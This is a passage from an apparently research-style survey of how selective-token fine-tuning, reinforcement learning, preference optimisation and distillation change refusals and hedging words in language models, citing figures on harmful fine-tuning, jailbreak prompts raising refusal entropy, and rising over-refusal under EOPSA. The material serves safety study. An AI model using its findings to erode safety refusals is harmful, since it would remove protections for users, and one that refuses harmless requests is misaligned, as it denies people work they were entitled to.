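where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the chosen words. Constraining "I" alone was enough to keep harmful responses between 0% and 2.9% after Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, compared with 24% to 32% without the penalty. When the training data consisted entirely of harmful examples, the rate was 0%, compared with 62.3%. The model learned the Alpaca data almost as well, with a loss on held-out examples of 0.80 or 0.81 instead of 0.79.

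Constraining randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, so the word "I" may not be the key to refusal. This seems to conflict with the PACT experiment, in which random tokens made almost no difference. The difference in method may explain why: Wang, Shi and colleagues changed which words a finished model could choose, whereas Bach and Tran held predictions steady during training. The model computes all its logits from the same internal state, so fixing one logit at every position limits how far that state can move. Constraining almost any word during training might therefore preserve refusals, along with much of the model's other behavior.

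Another of Bach and Tran's results supports this reading. In a setting where ordinary fine-tuning was unstable, the penalty raised average accuracy on a set of commonsense tests from 50.8% to 67.5%, a gain unrelated to refusals. Bach and Tran say it is uncertain why random tokens help.

### Overwriting a refusal and teaching one

Masking tokens means the model isn't trained to produce them, whether they belong to a refusal or an answer. The five-token mask protected refusals because it removed training towards answers, but masking the opening of an example refusal should remove most of what the model could learn from it.

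| What the model does now | Training response | Likely effect of dropping the opening tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Protects the refusal, even if it is a needless one |
| Answers | Refuses | Can stop the model learning to refuse |
| Refuses | Refuses | Little at first, but removes the correction if other training erodes the refusal |
| Answers | Answers | May reduce accidental damage to refusals, at some cost to the task |

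Li and colleagues' main experiment belongs in the top row. They started with a model that refused harmful requests and trained it on harmful answers to them, so dropping the openings of those answers could only help protect its refusals. Bach and Tran and the two groups led by researchers named Wang also started with models that refuse. None of these experiments involved teaching a model a refusal it lacked.

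A real dataset may contain several of these cases. A company might train a customer service model to decline requests for legal advice and to answer medical questions that the original model refused. A fixed five-token mask would weaken the training for both behaviors. TOSS would probably keep the new refusals in the loss, because both of its reference models should assign them a low probability. If both give the opening a probability of 0.01, the score is zero, which should fall well outside the top 10% that TOSS drops.

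Penalties such as PACT have a limitation similar to that of the fixed mask, because they tie the model to its old behaviour. Bach and Tran acknowledge that their method may make new safety requirements harder to meet.

### What confident conflicts do in each case

The same reasoning applies to Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), which gives little weight to confident conflicts. What follows is inferred from the formulas, not measured.

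A safety-trained model might give "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" a probability of 0.01 at the start of its response to a harmful request, with an entropy of 0.25. If the training response begins with "Sure", SFT pushes the model toward that word with a strength of 0.99. EAFT multiplies that strength by 0.25/3.00, which reduces it to about 0.08, so it would considerably slow the weakening of the refusal. The hard mask in Diao and colleagues' pilot experiment drops tokens low in both entropy and probability, so it would probably remove "Sure" from the loss altogether.

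A model that would comply gets an equally small push towards "Sorry", as in the earlier worked example. EAFT preserves whichever behaviour the model is already confident in, so it would hinder harmful fine-tuning of a safe model, safety training of an unsafe one, and training to reduce a safe model's needless refusals.

The protection weakens as repeated training makes "Sure" more likely, because the model becomes less certain and EAFT gives the word more weight. Disguised requests may get less protection from the start. Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to repeated training on a few templates, and argue that jailbreak prompts disturb this pattern and raise entropy. If so, the model would be less certain of refusing such a prompt, and EAFT would train more strongly on a harmful answer to it.

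Excess loss gives a different result because it depends on the reference model. Token Cleaning trains its reference model on part of the available data. If that part contains harmful answers, the reference model will learn to assign a high probability to "Sure", and the rule will keep the token that overwrites the refusal.

EAFT probably protects hedges less than it protects refusals. A safety-trained model often puts nearly all its probability on one way to begin a refusal, but a model about to hedge may split its probability between "probably", "around" and a plain "in". If the split is equal, the entropy is about 1.10. When the training text has the plain "in", EAFT gives that token a weight of 1.10/3.00, or about 0.37, which is more than four times the 0.08 in the refusal example. EAFT could therefore preserve a model's refusals while training on confident answers weakens its hedges.

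### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to measure how often a model refuses or hedges after training with EAFT, DFT, Token Cleaning or ssToken. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues tested a variant of TOSS that chose tokens with the utility model alone. The resulting model gave better answers on SlimOrca than the SFT model but was no safer.

This variant is probably close to Token Cleaning with a 10% cut. The utility part of the TOSS score is the token's loss under the utility model minus its loss under the original model, which is Token Cleaning's score with the sign reversed. Training the utility model on ordinary answers should change its prediction for "Sure" after a harmful request very little, so the token scores near zero and stays in the loss. That would explain why a rule designed for usefulness did not also protect refusals.

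The result doesn't show whether such a rule weakens refusals. The harmful examples taught the model to comply, so the experiment did not test whether the rule stops a model from learning to refuse. SFT on the same data had also already raised attack success to 87%, which left little room for a selective loss to raise it further.

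## What happens to hedges when reinforcement learning or preference optimisation updates only some tokens?

Leaving a hedge out of a reinforcement learning update can prevent a bad score from discouraging it or a good score from reinforcing it. The experiments so far mostly track words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in maths solutions. Standard training tends to remove unlikely uses of these words, and models trained with methods that keep or protect those uses usually score better at maths. None of these experiments measured hedges in answers to users.

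### One reward for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model write a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, of which two are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). Each token in a correct solution has an advantage A of 1.73, and each token in a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update pushes the logit of each token the model wrote by A(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. It therefore pushes down a sensible "perhaps" in a wrong solution as well as the arithmetic error that made the solution wrong.

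GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. To limit this, GRPO computes the ratio r = p_now / p_old for each token and clips the update when the ratio leaves a set range. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a large reasoning model, writes the rule as a mask. A token's weight is 0 in two cases and 1 otherwise:

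- A is positive and r is above 1 + ε_high.
- A is negative and r is below 1 − ε_low.

Clipping also makes the loss selective, and its upper limit affects rare words most. With ε_high at 0.28, a word with probability 0.01 drops out of the update once its probability passes 0.0128, but a word with probability 0.90 can never reach the ratio limit of 1.28, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.90, or 1.11. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives the general result that ratios vary much more for low-probability tokens, so a single range clips token groups unevenly and biases the average update. It proposes a separate range for each band of probability.

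The lower limit gives rare words some protection. With ε_low at 0.2, a batch stops pushing a word's probability down once it has fallen by about 20%. But the next batch starts from the reduced value, so ten such cuts in a row would leave the word with about a tenth of its original probability.

### The reflective words that clipping removed

The MiniMax team found that GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in their model, and traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare and had low probabilities in the base model. Their probability ratios rose so quickly that clipping removed them after the first update. Because the team made 16 rounds of updates per batch, these words missed most of the training. Raising the upper clipping limit did not help enough.

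Their replacement, CISPO, keeps every token in the update and caps the ratio, which it uses as a weight:

loss = −min(r, 1 + ε_high) · A · log p, with the weight treated as a constant.

Suppose the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in a correct solution, giving a ratio of 2. With ε_high at 0.28, GRPO drops the word, while CISPO continues to reinforce it with a weight of 1.28. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched the competition maths score of DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same method in MiniMax's later models.

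The evidence for CISPO is about accuracy. The team reports the loss of reflective words without giving word counts. The formula suggests that CISPO would do little to protect a hedge that doesn't raise the score. If a word's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 in wrong solutions, GRPO stops pushing it down, but CISPO has no lower limit and keeps pushing with a weight of 0.5.

### Updating only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy

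Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, chose tokens by entropy instead. They first measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672.

Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy tended to link steps of reasoning. They included "wait", "however" and "unless", but also "thus", "because", "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the reasoning can go in several directions from there.

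They then trained three base models on maths problems with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
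| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The gain grew with model size. On one competition test, the 32B model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. These results are strong evidence that most tokens can be left out of the update without harming maths performance. The longer responses could include more second-guessing, though length alone can't show that.

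The base model largely determines which positions are selected. After full DAPO training of the 14B model, 86.7% of the top-20% positions were the same ones the base model would have picked. So if a base model is confident at the position where a hedge belongs, this rule would probably exclude that position from the update for most of training.

The same goes for refusal openings in a model that already refuses. Their entropy is close to zero, so an entropy mask would neither reinforce nor directly weaken them.

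### How GRPO changes the use of "perhaps"

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that entropy is the wrong guide. They tracked five words ("but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however") while training Qwen3-14B-Base on maths. Before this training, the model sometimes writes these words, which they call "reasoning sparks", even when they are unlikely, and this can start a new line of reasoning.

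GRPO steadily removed the unlikely uses of the five words. By step 256, the model still wrote words such as "wait", but mostly as a fixed pattern at points where it gave them high probability and had low entropy.

If the same happened to "perhaps" in answers, the word could remain common but no longer indicate which claims are doubtful. Counting hedges would not detect this change.

Rewarding entropy on all tokens made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common, and average maths accuracy fell to 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for plain GRPO.

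### The filter and the penalty in Lp-Reg

Huang and colleagues' method, low-probability regularisation (Lp-Reg), is meant to protect useful exploratory words that are unlikely without also protecting irrelevant ones. It relies on their finding that, throughout training, among words with a probability below 0.1, the exploratory ones had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones.

At each position, the filter discards every token whose probability is at most 0.02 times that of the most likely token. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, producing a proxy distribution.

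Lp-Reg then adds a penalty, KL(proxy ‖ model in training), at positions where the written token meets three conditions:

1. Its probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for a larger model).
2. It survived the filter.
3. Its advantage is negative, so the update would make it less likely.

Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.80, which puts the cut-off at 0.016. This keeps "perhaps", at 0.020, and discards "cost", at 0.001. If the discarded tokens have a combined probability of 0.05, the proxy assigns "perhaps" a probability of 0.020/0.95, or about 0.021. The penalty grows if the model's own probability for "perhaps" approaches zero.

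The formula implies that the penalty protects hedges only weakly when the model is updated once per batch. The proxy then comes from the current model, so the penalty's upward push on "perhaps" is 0.021 − 0.020, or about 0.001. With an advantage of −0.58, the reward term pushes the word down by about 0.57. The penalty can't cancel that, so some of its benefit may come from moving probability away from noise at these positions. Its upward push is stronger with several updates per batch, because the proxy then comes from the older model that generated the responses.

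The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base on five maths benchmarks, with one update or eight updates per batch.

| Method | One update | Eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.43% | 51.13% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.40% | not reported |
| Top 20% by entropy | 57.51% | 55.88% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.17% | 57.08% |

The 60.17% is 2.66 points above the top-20% rule, the best earlier method. Like the other methods' scores, it is the best from any point in training. With eight updates, Lp-Reg scored slightly below the rival method KL-Cov, which reached 57.29%. On Qwen2.5-32B, Lp-Reg's best average was 52.54%, about one point ahead of its closest rival.

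Further tests support the design. Training collapsed without the filter, and accuracy did not improve when Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead. The five words also stayed more frequent under Lp-Reg than under GRPO throughout training. This result is the most direct evidence that a change to the loss can preserve words that express doubt.

### Are these words high-entropy or not?

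The two papers seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues list "wait" and "however" among the words with the highest entropy. Huang and colleagues report that high-entropy tokens are mostly functional terms and formatting, such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. They find "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" among the least likely tokens instead.

Both can be right, partly because Wang and colleagues ranked words by average entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the top 1%, where common words have an advantage. For example, a line break that appeared 50,000 times and was highly uncertain in 2% of cases would supply 1,000 high-entropy tokens. If "wait" appeared 500 times and was always highly uncertain, it would supply only 500, despite having a far higher average entropy.

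The models also differed. Wang and colleagues measured a finished reasoning model, while Huang and colleagues measured a base model at the first step of reinforcement learning. A finished model may have learned to treat "wait" as one of several plausible next tokens, whereas a base model would treat it as unlikely.

An unlikely word can also appear where entropy is low, as in a confident conflict. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, similarly reports that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even at a major turn in the argument, while punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy. Averaging entropy over four to eight consecutive tokens identified the important points more reliably.

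An entropy mask therefore probably keeps many uses of "wait" but drops the ones that interrupt a confident line of reasoning.

### How preference optimisation picks tokens

Preference optimisation can push a hedge up or down depending on whether it appears in the preferred response. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses the loss

−log σ(β [Σ_chosen log(p / p_ref) − Σ_rejected log(p / p_ref)]),

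where p_ref is a token's probability under a frozen reference model. Each sum runs over all the tokens in a response. Selective versions drop or reweight some of them.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SePO. It first trains a small "oracle" model with ordinary DPO, then scores each token as log(p_oracle / p_ref). A high score means preference training made the token more likely. SePO then trains the main model on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one.

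Selecting tokens this way could magnify annotators' preferences about hedging. Suppose the reference model gives "probably" a probability of 0.10. If annotators tend to prefer careful answers, the oracle might give it 0.30, for a score of 1.10. SePO would then probably train on the word in chosen responses but not in rejected ones, so training would only push its probability up. If annotators prefer confident answers, the oracle might give it 0.03, for a score of −1.20. SePO would then train on the word only in rejected responses, which would push its probability down. Full DPO would push it up in chosen responses and down in rejected ones in both cases. Yang and colleagues evaluated SePO on general chat benchmarks, so they did not test this.

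Other rules would treat the same word differently. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) keeps the tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their response, about 40% of tokens at the start of training. This rule would keep a hedge the model rarely uses and would usually drop a well-learned refusal opening. Training only on the high-probability tokens brought no improvement on a chat benchmark, and training on a random selection did worse than training on every token.

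Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, mask a fixed list of very common tokens. One such list has 50 entries, including "the", "is", "or", "can" and the comma. Fragments made only of common tokens matched human preferences 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. "Probably" and "sorry" are too rare to make such a list, so they would stay in the loss. But "or", "can" and the comma are among the ten highest-scoring safety tokens that PACT found in Qwen's refusals, so even words that carry little preference signal on average can be part of how a model refuses.

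### Results on harmlessness and truthfulness

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, provide the clearest safety results for this group of methods. They train one model to favour chosen responses and another to favour rejected ones, then weight each token by how much the two disagree:

weight = exp(±s), where s = log(p₊ / p₋), limited to between −0.5 and 1.5.

The sign is positive in chosen responses and negative in rejected ones. Weights in a chosen response therefore range from 0.61 to 4.5, so the method never drops a token completely. In an example about using hacked customer data, safety-related words in the chosen response got higher weights.

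The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe. The last three rows differ in how the researchers built the pair of models used for weighting. Column headings give the model and the preference dataset.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
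| TIS-DPO, one model with opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| TIS-DPO, two SFT models | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly in the last row. With equal weights on all tokens, the safe rate for LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF was 74.9%, so the improvement came from the weights. Random weights lowered the safe rate to 21%, but that control is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as between −0.5 and 1.5, and a negative weight would train the model in the wrong direction.

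These results show that emphasising some tokens can make a model much safer when the preference data is about safety and the scoring models were trained on it. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which scores tokens by risk, also reports fewer unsafe responses without a loss of helpfulness. Neither result shows whether the models refused more often, added more warnings or simply wrote safer content.

Evidence on truthfulness is much thinner. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) have the model learn a weight for each token during training, and many of the weights are zero. They trained one model to summarise online posts. Its summaries were more relevant for a given level of variety in wording, but scored worse on a measure that combines faithfulness to the source with diversity. The summaries may therefore have been less accurate, but the measure can't separate faithfulness from diversity.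 They also trained a model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but tested it on reasoning and instruction-following.

### From reasoning traces to answers

The findings about clipping should apply to hedges anywhere in a response, because clipping depends on a token's probability and advantage, not its meaning. The findings about usefulness are less likely to apply to hedges that come after the final answer, since those can't help the model get the answer right.

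For such a hedge, the pushes from a correctness reward cancel on average. Suppose a model has just given a wrong answer, with an advantage of −0.58, and adds "I'm not certain" 20% of the time. Treat the phrase as a single token:

- When the model hedges, the push on the hedge is −0.58 × 0.80 = −0.46. This happens 20% of the time and contributes −0.09.
- When it doesn't hedge, the push on the hedge is 0.58 × 0.20 = 0.12. This happens 80% of the time and contributes +0.09.

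A correctness reward therefore doesn't directly favour keeping or dropping this hedge, even though the hedge is exactly right. An entropy mask doesn't change that, because it drops the whole position whichever word the model wrote. Clipping can favour one choice, because the ratio depends on the word written, and a rare hedge reaches the clipping limits sooner than a common alternative.

A hedge before the answer can affect the answer itself. The reward will therefore discourage writing "it's probably" if the phrase makes the model more likely to guess, and encourage it if the phrase leads the model to check again.

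The balance also holds only at that position. Updates at other positions change parameters the model uses for the whole response, so a model that learns to stop writing "perhaps" in its reasoning might also write it less in its answers. The maths experiments were poorly suited to detecting this because a typical prompt asks for the final answer in a box, which leaves little room for a hedge.

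## What happens to hedges and refusals in distillation?

Distillation compares the student's next-token predictions with the teacher's at every position, so it directly trains hedges that follow the answer, which a correctness reward does not. The student therefore picks up the teacher's habits of hedging and refusing along with its skill. In the most striking experiments so far, hedges disappeared under a loss that covered every token, so they can be lost without a selective loss. Selecting tokens affects which of the teacher's habits the student learns.

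### How a teacher changes a word's probability

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at each position of that response. Training then reduces the divergence between the two models. A common choice is the reverse KL divergence:

loss = average over positions of Σ p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)),

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for vocabulary item v. Forward KL swaps the two distributions.

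*TIP* (Xu, Sang et al., 2026) derives the gradient for forward KL. Training pushes the logit of each token v by p_T(v) − p_S(v), the teacher's probability for v minus the student's. SFT is the case in which the teacher puts all its probability on the token in the training text. If the student gives "perhaps" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the push on "perhaps" is −0.25, whichever token the student wrote and whether or not its solution is correct.

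Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy's prompt includes extra information, such as a correct solution, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without it.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Kim and colleagues measured how much the extra information changes what the teacher writes. They took 100 maths problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted ten epistemic markers in its output, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

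| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Markers per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning trace | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning trace | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Markers fell from 182.5 to 8.8 largely because responses became seven times shorter. The rate of markers also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

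A teacher that is given the solution has good reason to write confidently. The student learns the same confidence but can't justify it, because it won't have the solution to a new problem. To test the effect, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct solutions written without help and, separately, on 800 correct solutions written with access to the full solution.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
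|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided solutions | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided, confident solutions | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training solution was correct, so errors in the data can't explain the collapse. Length might explain part of it. The guided solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the model learned to write out less working as well as to express less doubt.

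On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23, whereas GRPO slightly raised both. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to count expressions of uncertainty, including phrases that a list of single words misses, such as "I'm not entirely sure". Responses averaged 21.4 of these expressions before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation.

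The model also became more certain internally, with its average token entropy falling from 0.378 to 0.248. A test that only checks whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence could miss this change, because both moved in the same direction.

Simple remedies did little. A teacher told to include as much uncertainty as possible used 31.4 uncertainty markers instead of 8.8, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline. Letting the teacher update along with the student made things worse, because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

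In these experiments, the fine-tuning loss covered whole solutions and the distillation loss covered every token of the student's responses, so no step dropped any tokens.

### Do the words themselves matter?

Shorter responses and fewer markers arrived together, so Kim and colleagues ran a causal test. They trained the model with ordinary GRPO but overrode the advantage wherever it wrote one of the ten markers:

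new advantage = min(A, −0.5).

This is roughly the opposite of Lp-Reg, which keeps training from making such words less likely. Here, each marker became less likely even in a correct solution. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The researchers suggest that ten words don't cover every way of expressing doubt.

The result shows that suppressing these words can lower accuracy, but not that expressing doubt is what helps. A model that avoids "wait" and "check" may also skip the rechecking that these words introduce.

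In a companion study, Kim and colleagues removed doubt another way, by telling five models to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps". They collected 800 correct solutions from each and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. The table gives the percentage of AIME24 problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Before | After training on traces without expressed uncertainty | Problems lost, out of 30 |
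|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |

With only 30 problems, the drops in the three Qwen models could be partly chance. The two DeepSeek reasoning models lost more.

Banning the words had a milder effect than training, which changes the model's habit rather than just some of its wording. Blocking nine markers while two reasoning models were generating text lowered accuracy by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. Similarly, in the PACT experiment, a model without its stock refusal words mostly still failed to give harmful help.

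Adding doubt can also help. The researchers cut off failed solutions partway through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. This corrected around 15% of the failures. When they cut the solution at 90% of its length, simply letting the model try again corrected almost none.

The study includes a proof that occasional doubt is enough to reach the right answer. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, and each expression removes at least δ of the remaining uncertainty, then reducing the uncertainty from H₀ to η takes at most (H₀ − η)/(ρδ) steps on average. The proof assumes that expressing doubt is informative, so the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

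These doubts are useful even though they are inaccurate. Some corrections in the reasoning models' traces began without any visible error, and on average only 24% of these occurred in solutions that had gone wrong.

### Narrow tasks hide the cost

Self-distillation doesn't always lower accuracy. In earlier work on science questions, tool use and coding, it beat GRPO with shorter responses and fewer markers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks were. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions but only six types, and the coding set had 131 problems, used for both training and evaluation. Their own maths set had 14,000 problems, and they tested the model on different ones.

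To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation's training score fell behind GRPO's. But on problems outside the training set, the models trained on the fewest problems deteriorated most.

Suppressing doubt did no measurable harm as long as the model stayed on narrow, repetitive tasks. A developer whose test questions resemble the training questions would see only the gain. The scores also count only correct answers, so they don't measure whether a chemistry model still signals which of its answers are uncertain.

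### Would a selective loss have kept the markers?

Selecting tokens for high entropy, or for disagreement between teacher and student, would probably have reduced the markers further, because either rule would keep most of them in the training loss. In unguided solutions, the markers had an average entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. Teacher and student also disagreed on them, with divergences ranging from 1.9 times the mean for one form of "wait" to 6.8 times for one form of "hmm".

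In this setting, keeping hedges in the loss makes the student drop them. The teacher has seen the answer and gives a low probability to words like "maybe", so each hedge included in the loss trains the student to use them less. Masking hedges would remove that direct pressure, although training on neighbouring tokens could still make them less likely. This is an inference from the measurements, because Kim and colleagues did not test token selection.

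### Half the tokens, and the errors that entropy misses

Token selection is attractive in distillation because it saves memory. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, keeping half the tokens cut peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes.

Tokens are sorted by the student's entropy and by its divergence from the teacher. On 40% to 47% of tokens, the student is confident and its predictions match the teacher's, so there is little to learn. Another 3% to 15% are confident errors, where the student gives a high probability to a word that the teacher gives a low one. In one example, the student's entropy was 0.02 and it gave the variable "k" a probability of 99.8%, while the teacher gave the number 2 a higher probability than "k".

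Xu and colleagues prove that a rule based on entropy alone misses such tokens. Take any score that depends only on the student's entropy, never falls as entropy rises, and is zero when entropy is zero. A confident error then scores close to zero, just like a confident correct prediction, and no threshold can separate them. Their remedy is a score that is high when either quantity is high:

s = h + d − h·d,

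where h is entropy and d is divergence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A confident error with h = 0.05 and d = 0.80 scores 0.81.

They also ranked tokens by forward KL multiplied by 1 − h to test confident errors separately. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for three teacher-student pairs.

| Tokens in the loss | Qwen3, 8B to 4B | Llama, 70B to 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
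| All | 76.7 | 71.0 | 55.1 |
| 50%, by entropy | 78.6 | 74.0 | 54.9 |
| 50%, by combined score | 79.1 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| 20%, by entropy | 74.1 | 73.6 | 54.0 |
| 20%, by combined score | 77.6 | 74.2 | 55.8 |
| 10%, by entropy | 70.8 | 72.5 | 55.1 |
| 10%, confident errors | 76.1 | 70.4 | 54.1 |

Training on half the tokens matched or beat full training, even when the tokens were chosen by entropy alone. It is harder to tell why the combined score did better, because the entropy rule sampled tokens at random in proportion to their entropy, while the combined rule always took the highest scores. The last row is more informative, because it shows that training on a tenth of the tokens, nearly all of which an entropy rule would miss, came within about one point of full training on every pair.

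On a travel-planning benchmark, training on the 20% of tokens that most resembled confident errors scored higher than training on all tokens, at 12.6% against 11.7% with one teacher and 13.6% against 12.8% with another. A single confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan. The study did not test refusals or hedging, but a model that is about to comply with a harmful request makes the same kind of error.

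### Training only on the turn towards refusal

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) applies selection directly to safety. The teacher is the student model with a hint in its prompt that the request is harmful and the model must refuse. The student writes its reasoning without the hint.

About 8% of positions held more than 80% of the divergence between the two. The researchers sorted these high-divergence positions by meaning, using the most likely word from each model. Three categories count as safety-critical:

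- The teacher turns away from the task, for example with "But" where the student would continue with "Then".
- The teacher moves from doing the task to assessing it, for example from "make" to "check".
- Either model's word names a risk or a refusal, such as "illegal" or "refuse".

These categories made up 29.0% of the high-divergence tokens and 48.3% of those tokens' divergence. The rest was grammar, changes of phrasing, and places where both models preferred the same word with different confidence. Over the whole response, however, the safety-critical tokens held just 7.3% of the divergence during training, so most of a full loss comes from other tokens.

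Before training, a language model compiles word lists for each category. EOPSA then looks up each pair of words in these lists and trains only on matches, using forward KL. As a harmful response gets longer, the teacher becomes less able to steer it back to a refusal, so EOPSA caps the student's responses at a length where the teacher still succeeds at least 75% of the time. In the main run, the cap was 128 tokens at first and 1,024 after 50 steps.

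The table compares EOPSA with the same kind of distillation on all tokens. Safety is the average share of harmful requests that the model blocked. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it did not fully answer.

| Model and training | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 |
| All tokens | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 |
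| Qwen3-4B, original | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7 |
| All tokens | 94.2% | 4.0% | 73.9 |
| EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 45.2% | 1.4% | 66.7 |
| All tokens | 75.6% | 5.4% | 66.1 |
| EOPSA | 96.1% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

EOPSA trained the smallest model on about 7 tokens per response instead of 654. Compared with full training, EOPSA was safer in every case and preserved more reasoning ability, but it nearly tripled over-refusal on the DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the word filter alone raised safety from 83.5% to 89.2%, and the length limit alone raised it to 86.1%.

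Another comparison on that model held the response length at 128 tokens and trained on about 2% of positions.

| Positions in the loss | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random 2% | 80.4% | 61.3 |
| 2% with the highest divergence | 85.3% | 61.6 |
| 2% chosen by meaning | 90.0% | 62.8 |

Training on all 128 tokens gave a safety score of 84.2%. The choice of tokens matters, but training on a random 2% of them did almost as well. The model still reached 79.3% when Liu and colleagues trained it only on positions where both models preferred the same word, which excludes every position where the teacher's top choice would have changed the response.

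That result limits how far the warnings about masked refusal openings apply to distillation. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, rather than from a single token as in SFT. When the teacher is refusing, it probably gives refusal words extra weight at many positions, so the student can learn the tendency to refuse from those positions even when the opening is masked.

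A position counts as a turn away from the task if the teacher's word is on a list that includes "but", "wait" and "maybe", and the student's word is not. The rule therefore mostly adds words of doubt and warning, whereas the maths teacher removed them. There are exceptions, such as an example in the paper that counts a switch from "maybe" to "but", although both words are on the list.

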